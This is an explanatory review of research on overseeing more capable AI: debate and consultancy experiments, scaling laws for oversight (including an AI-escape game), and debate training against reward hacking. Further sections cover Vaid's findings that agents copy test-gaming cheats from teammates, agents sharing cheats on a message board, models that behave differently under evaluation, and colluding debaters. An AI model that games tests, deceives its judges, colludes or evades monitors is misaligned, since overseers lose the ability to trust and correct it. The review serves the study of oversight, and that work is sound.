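Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged factual claims about the disease, for example that home-made cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, acted as debater or consultant over three rounds and answered the participants' questions.

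| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Everyone | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream views by about seven points. Consultancy harmed those with mainstream views, perhaps because a wrong consultant could mislead them about details even when their general view was sound. For sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

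In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the AI consultant argued against it. The judge kept the right answer in only 49 per cent of them. Across all consultancy sessions, judges had some ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, but they accepted most of the wrong ones. They rejected the consultant's answer 37 per cent of the time when it was wrong (the hit rate) and 16 per cent of the time when it was right (the false alarm rate).

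Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing a consultant they would have scored better by always answering "50 per cent".

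### When the AI system is usually right

An assigned consultant is wrong half the time, and ordinary users would soon notice an AI system that was wrong that often. A system that is usually right may be harder to oversee, because people have good reason to trust it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two branches of law and the invented language Lojban. They could question an older OpenAI model and knew it was right most of the time. Its answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

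People scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have scored 75 per cent by copying all its answers, but they would have caught none of its errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight here. People gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a hit rate of about 38 per cent. When the model was right, they rejected its answer about 18 per cent of the time. These rates are very close to those in the COVID-19 consultancies.

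The 38 per cent figure overstates how well people detected the model's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model happened to argue for the right answer during the conversation, and in several others people were lucky or had made a slip. People actually detected the error in 40 cases, about a fifth of the model's errors, by drawing out contradictions or piecing the answer together from what the model told them.

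Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a very short form of debate. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall, and their confidence matched their accuracy less closely. In a second experiment, people could check a model's long answers online. Checking made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Detailed guidance from the model on how to check its answers did not help overall.

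Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful study from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Many may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model, a rule that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

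### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges of the same debates. Most did not become significantly more accurate.

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly, so debate could improve their accuracy only slightly. The researchers then told some judges to start from a false view of the topic and others from a true one, which lowered the judges' average accuracy to about 50 per cent. With these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from debate and GPT-4o gained seven, but the others gained little or nothing.

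Panels of AI judges had the same weakness that Goldman saw in experts who copy one another. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When all the judges were copies of one model, they tended to give in to the majority, and requiring them to agree made them less accurate. In seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers had also given those judges different personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

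Elasky and colleagues suggest when a weaker AI judge will benefit from debate. Their judges saw a programming problem or visual puzzle and a stronger model's solution. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, in which the model defended its solution unopposed.

Adding the critic raised the judge's overall score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones, so the critic had made them better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just more sceptical.

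In those pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without testing it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A judge can also check a criticism by working through the code or puzzle, which is much harder to do with a claim about medicine.

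### What happens as the skill gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will fare as AI systems pull further ahead of their overseers. They had 15 AI models play four games, each taking turns as the overseer and as the adversary trying to defeat oversight. In debate, the overseer was the judge. The researchers then gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess:

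chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((A − O) / 400))

Here O is the overseer's rating in the game and A is the adversary's. If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on a public website where people compare chatbots. They expected performance at a game to be very poor below some level of general ability, to rise steadily above it, and to level off once models played as well as possible. The slope of the rising part shows how much extra general ability helps in each role. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at deceiving them. In a game about hiding flaws in computer code, the adversary gained more from extra ability than the overseer did.

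Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If overseeing a much stronger model directly works 50 per cent of the time, and each of two smaller steps works 80 per cent of the time, the two-step chain works 64 per cent of the time. Adding steps helps only if it makes each one reliable enough to outweigh the extra chances of failure.

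With the best number of steps, the model predicts these success rates when the final system is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Overseers' predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate figure means that the judge has almost no ability left to tell which side is right, since a judge who picked a side at random would win 50 per cent of debates. The figure is far higher than those for the other games, but in those games an overseer who acted at random would almost never win.

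All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings, listed in the team's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap the researchers could observe was 274 points. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive but did not train them to, and training might have made them much better at it.

### Systems trained to persuade the judge

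Developers train many models by rewarding answers that a judge approves of. If the judge makes predictable mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes an AI judge that believed a consultant about 90 per cent of the time. Training a model against such a judge would do little to favour correct answers over incorrect ones.

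The first attempt to train models as debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) succeeded in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by having a model debate itself. According to Michael, debate was the only method they tested in which a stronger speaker made the judge significantly more accurate.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also protects the judge while training continues. They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a fixed, weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the simpler version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was correct. In debate, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes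 favoured the solution, for example, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse, because it was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not collapse after its peak. Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 without it. Training with the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate with the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap.

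The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy peaked because they knew the right answers. For many real tasks nobody knows the right answers, so developers would not know when to stop training. A blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gives the example of code that has to be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests.

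Debate did not remove the danger of manipulation. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers take such measures. But a word limit can prevent a critic from explaining a real but complicated flaw.

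They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics problems. The solutions improved there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Such a critic makes the judge more sceptical of both sound and flawed work, as opposing experts did with mock jurors. The two teams used different models and problems, and Wells and colleagues' debaters had nearly mastered their problems before training, so it is hard to say why the judge performed better in one experiment than the other.

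### Checks that don't depend on persuasion

Zhang and colleagues propose that people should accept an AI system's claim only after it passes checks with a known chance of exposing a falsehood, however persuasive the system's argument is. Suppose the claim is that a conference timetable meets 20 requirements. If five are unmet, each random check has a 25 per cent chance of finding a problem, and 11 checks will find at least one about 96 per cent of the time. If only one is unmet, random checking is so inefficient that the organiser might as well check all 20.

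Every extra check also gives the person another chance to make a mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time will complete 11 without a mistake only about 80 per cent of the time, so a sound timetable could fail in up to a fifth of reviews. Zhang and colleagues work out when several small checks are more reliable than one large one, given the reviewer's skill, effort and tiredness. They have tested the idea only in simulations between AI models, so they have not measured how reliably people would carry out the checks.

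## Which lessons hold for AI more capable than its overseers

If an AI system is more capable than every human expert, its overseers may have no known correct answers to check its work against. Several writers have therefore looked for guidance in human institutions, where people have long supervised others who know more than they do.

### Organisations, science and a child on the throne

The blogger yondonfu argues in *Supervising unreliable experts* that much of the world economy already depends on solving this problem. All experts make mistakes, and organisations limit the damage with reporting lines, reviews by colleagues, "red teams" who attack the work to find its weak points, and meetings about what went wrong. Supervisors also need to learn from these methods, because someone who loses touch with the work will eventually make bad decisions. Supervisors don't have to know as much as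 the experts, but a successful economy doesn't show that they catch most mistakes, since garages, for example, stay in business while doing a great deal of unnecessary work.

Scientists have often proposed correct theories that nobody could check at the time, and experiments later confirmed many of them. But science relies on researchers who care about the answer and report their findings honestly. When they don't, even crude fraud can go unnoticed for years. The history of science is therefore more encouraging about honest AI systems than about dishonest ones.

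Economists study delegation as a relationship between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, points out that their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict only modest losses for the principal. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch appointing people to run the kingdom, and doubts that cleverer appointees would leave the child worse off. In his summary of the research, agents are harder to oversee when their actions are hidden, results are noisy, few others could do the job, or agents can easily coordinate.

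Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that these models describe different situations and are too brittle to settle the matter. In most of them, the principal knows what kinds of action are possible. Hanson answers that real employers often don't know this either, and that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for it. But other adults are as clever as the young monarch's ministers and can warn the child about them, an advantage that humanity might lack.

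AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* treats organisations as the cleverer party. Organisations such as hospitals can do far more than any one person, and people have long tried to control them. A commenter objects that outsiders can often see a corporation's mistakes, whereas even a grandmaster can't find a mistake in a modern chess program's play. The author replies that institutions may still offer useful examples of attempts to constrain something powerful in advance.

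### Checks that fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that overseers and overseen have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but legislators have several checks on them. The bank publishes minutes, its officials must explain their decisions, and politicians can eventually replace them. If one check is weak, the others can still work, as long as they don't all miss the same failures. Rost expects all of these checks to weaken together when the overseen party is a vastly more capable AI system, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance for themselves.

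Rost also distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict reoffending, was hard to examine because its developer kept the method secret, although the model was simple. Disclosure can solve that problem, but it can't help people follow reasoning that is beyond their understanding.

Rost assumes that the AI system is far beyond human ability, so the argument doesn't show how wide the gap must be before these checks fail. The argument also concerns a single system with power to govern, and Rost accepts that several systems checking one another might do better. When the gap is narrower, how well oversight works depends a lot on the method people use.

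### Complaints from users

Complaints work when someone notices the harm, minds it and knows where to report it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a chief executive who supervises an AI coding agent but has no technical training and can't read the code. The agent proposes to rewrite the login code, then discovers a hidden bug that the change would expose. The executive sees only failed logins and user complaints, which would at least show that something was wrong. If the change had made the program slightly less secure instead, users might not have noticed.

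Complaints may reveal a flaw in an AI system more easily than a flaw in a doctor's practice, because millions of people may use the same system. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 1,000, and 1.5 per cent of those harmed complain, the rate at which negligently injured patients in New York filed claims. A doctor with 2,000 patients would harm two of them and probably receive no complaints. An AI system with ten million users would harm 10,000 and attract about 150 complaints, which could reveal the flaw if somebody collected them in one place. But if the harmed users were satisfied, like the people who bought prescriptions from Michael Lapaglia, there might be no complaints to collect.

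### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Colleagues can notice what clients miss, so developers might have AI agents watch one another. However, doctors often stay silent about colleagues out of loyalty or fear for their careers. AI agents may have neither motive, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that they can behave much worse around other agents than alone.

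Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The table combines results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
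|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always marked "rejected" | 34% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But other agents could still learn from rejected cheats how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw one went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

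Honest agents could help by speaking up early. A warning in the team chat kept cheating down to 20 per cent of agents when the record did not show whether the cheat was acceptable, but 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning when the record already listed the cheat as "accepted".

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted a cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The habit did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat later cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

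Some models behaved better than others. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems on which honest work would always fail a test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which agents learned ways to cheat from one another on a message board. The foundation has no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would make them unlikely to report others.

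### Testing the same system many times

Patterns across many cases exposed police officers and doctors whom no single case would have exposed. This method suits AI well, because overseers can log everything a system does and create as many test cases as they like. Much as in the Swiss dental study, researchers could give an AI system the same patient's records thousands of times, changing only the patient's apparent income, to see whether it recommends more treatment for poorer people.

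Overseers can also question copies of the system separately, as police do with suspects. If two copies contradict each other about what a piece of code does, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because copies with the same training can make the same mistake.

Even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n tests is:

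1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 tests, an overseer has a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The same tests have a 97 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, which would happen about 100 times in ten million uses.

The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Rost cites the concern that a model could appear to share its developers' goals during evaluation and pursue other goals afterwards. A very capable system might also influence the measures people use to judge it. Unlike Harold Shipman, it may well know that people are checking.

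### Independent judges, rules and sanctions

British medical tribunals include outsiders and use detailed guidance. People who judge an AI system are outsiders too, but they may work for the company that sells it or depend on other AI systems for help. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for assuming, without demonstrating, that oversight of its AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of its employees. It also warns that if AI systems help write the monitors and logging software that later oversee AI, those safeguards are no longer independent.

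Rules also leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare aligning AI to writing contracts, which can't cover every situation. A new doctor can fill such gaps with knowledge from training and ordinary life, and a senior colleague can find out in conversation whether the doctor has understood. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people need to spell out this background for an AI system in advance, in a form they can inspect later.

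The threat of losing a licence may deter a doctor, but it is unclear what would deter an AI system. In Vaid's experiment, most agents copied the cheat even when a penalty appeared in the record. A sanction can still work without deterring anyone, because a developer that withdraws a model can stop every copy it runs, whereas striking off one doctor doesn't stop the others. Governments can also fine the developer, which has money to lose.

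All of this requires somebody to detect the misconduct and enforce the sanction. Carlier and Davidson discuss Stuart Armstrong's objection that most economic models take enforcement for granted, an assumption that may be unsafe with advanced AI. They reply that people would promptly stop using AI systems if they could not enforce agreements with them. But people might notice the problem too late, or already depend on the systems when they notice it.

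### Logs that nobody can read

Body cameras helped civilian reviewers most when the reviewers could understand the footage. A log of an AI agent's actions can be more complete than police footage if the agent can't alter the log. The reasoning a model writes down as it works is more like an officer's own statement. It can leave out the real causes of the model's behaviour, according to research Vaid cites.

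AI agents can also produce far more material than people can review. New York's investigators already struggle to watch all the footage they collect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) asks how many agents one expert can oversee before fatigue causes too many errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that oversight is hardest to scale up when tasks are easy to do but hard to verify. AI monitors could read the agents' logs instead, but they have the same kinds of weakness as the agents.

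### Opposing AI systems

Opposing experts are most useful when their interests conflict and they can point to evidence that the judge can check. In court, a rich litigant can often hire a better expert. An AI developer could avoid this imbalance by giving both sides copies of the same model and rewarding each for exposing the other's mistakes.

When two copies of a model debate, both may miss a mistake that they share, just as two experts may share their profession's bias. Using different models would help, unless they learned the same mistake from similar data. The debaters may also collude. Hanson lists easy coordination among the things that make human agents hard to oversee, and copies of one model might coordinate especially easily. Debate has helped human judges modestly so far, and should help more when a debater can point to a flaw that the judge can confirm without trusting either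 side.

### A proof that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can rely on a computer-checked proof without following the whole argument. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. The conjecture was that if the points of a smooth four-dimensional space can be matched one to one with those of a four-dimensional sphere, continuously in both directions, then they can also be matched smoothly in both directions, with no sharp corners. A single counterexample refutes it, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof that one exists.

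Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier results and permitted axioms. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean code in the files it examined. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 900 hours to read them. The kernel applies the same rules to every line, however persuasive or obscure the argument is.

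People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. In words, the formal version of the conjecture is:

for every smooth four-dimensional space M, if M is homotopy equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere, then M is smoothly equivalent to it

OpenAI's theorem is that this statement is false. Being "homotopy equivalent" is a looser condition than having the same topology, so a careful lay reader might think the formal statement was the wrong one. A topologist could explain that Michael Freedman proved in 1982 that the same spaces satisfy both conditions in this case. The lay reader still needs a topologist's help, but with a few lines instead of hundreds of thousands.

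A small mistake in the statement could make the proof worthless. If somebody left out the homotopy equivalence condition, ordinary flat four-dimensional space would be a counterexample. Lean would correctly accept a trivial proof, but the result would be irrelevant to the conjecture.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a proof is valid from what the theorem means. It advises users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the same suspicion as deliberate attempts to mislead. For the strictest check, someone writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called Comparator then checks that the submission proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. The person writing the trusted statement could still make a mistake, and the checking software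 could have faults.

The statement doesn't have to come from the party under review. OpenAI adapted its version from Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean, and Google DeepMind publishes its own formal version, so reviewers can compare the two. They must also check the definitions that the statement uses, such as the one for "smooth". A strange definition that appears only inside the proof can't make a sound checker accept a false conclusion. The TauCetiProject, which also uses Lean, instructs reviewers to look for formal statements that are empty or don't match what the author meant.

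Lean checked only one theorem, which doesn't cover all the results in OpenAI's six papers, such as the result that there are infinitely many such spaces. One of the papers reaches a counterexample by a different route, using methods the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that this route might be "nonsense" because it had no Lean proof yet, and invited others to help write one. Understanding a proof also takes longer than checking it. In November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

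### Advice that takes years to judge

Most professional advice can't be checked by software the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Suppose an AI system recommends pension investments that grow at 5 per cent a year, when a sensible alternative would grow at 6. After 40 years, a lump sum invested on its advice would be nearly a third smaller.

The client could easily fail to notice, because the difference between two investments also varies by chance. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year and is independent from year to year. Statisticians often want an average difference to be at least twice its standard error before they take it seriously. The number of years needed is then:

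(2 × 5 / 1)² = 100

Studying thousands of clients would not help much if they all held the same investments, because luck would affect all their results in the same way. Repeated tests could show whether the system gives consistent advice, but not whether the advice is good.

Rost suggests limiting very capable systems to areas where people can assess the results. That would be safer, but it would rule out much of the advice people most want. A reviewer of pension advice, for example, could confirm today that the system calculated the fees correctly and respected the client's limits on risk, but would have to use their own judgement about whether its assumptions about the next 40 years were reasonable.
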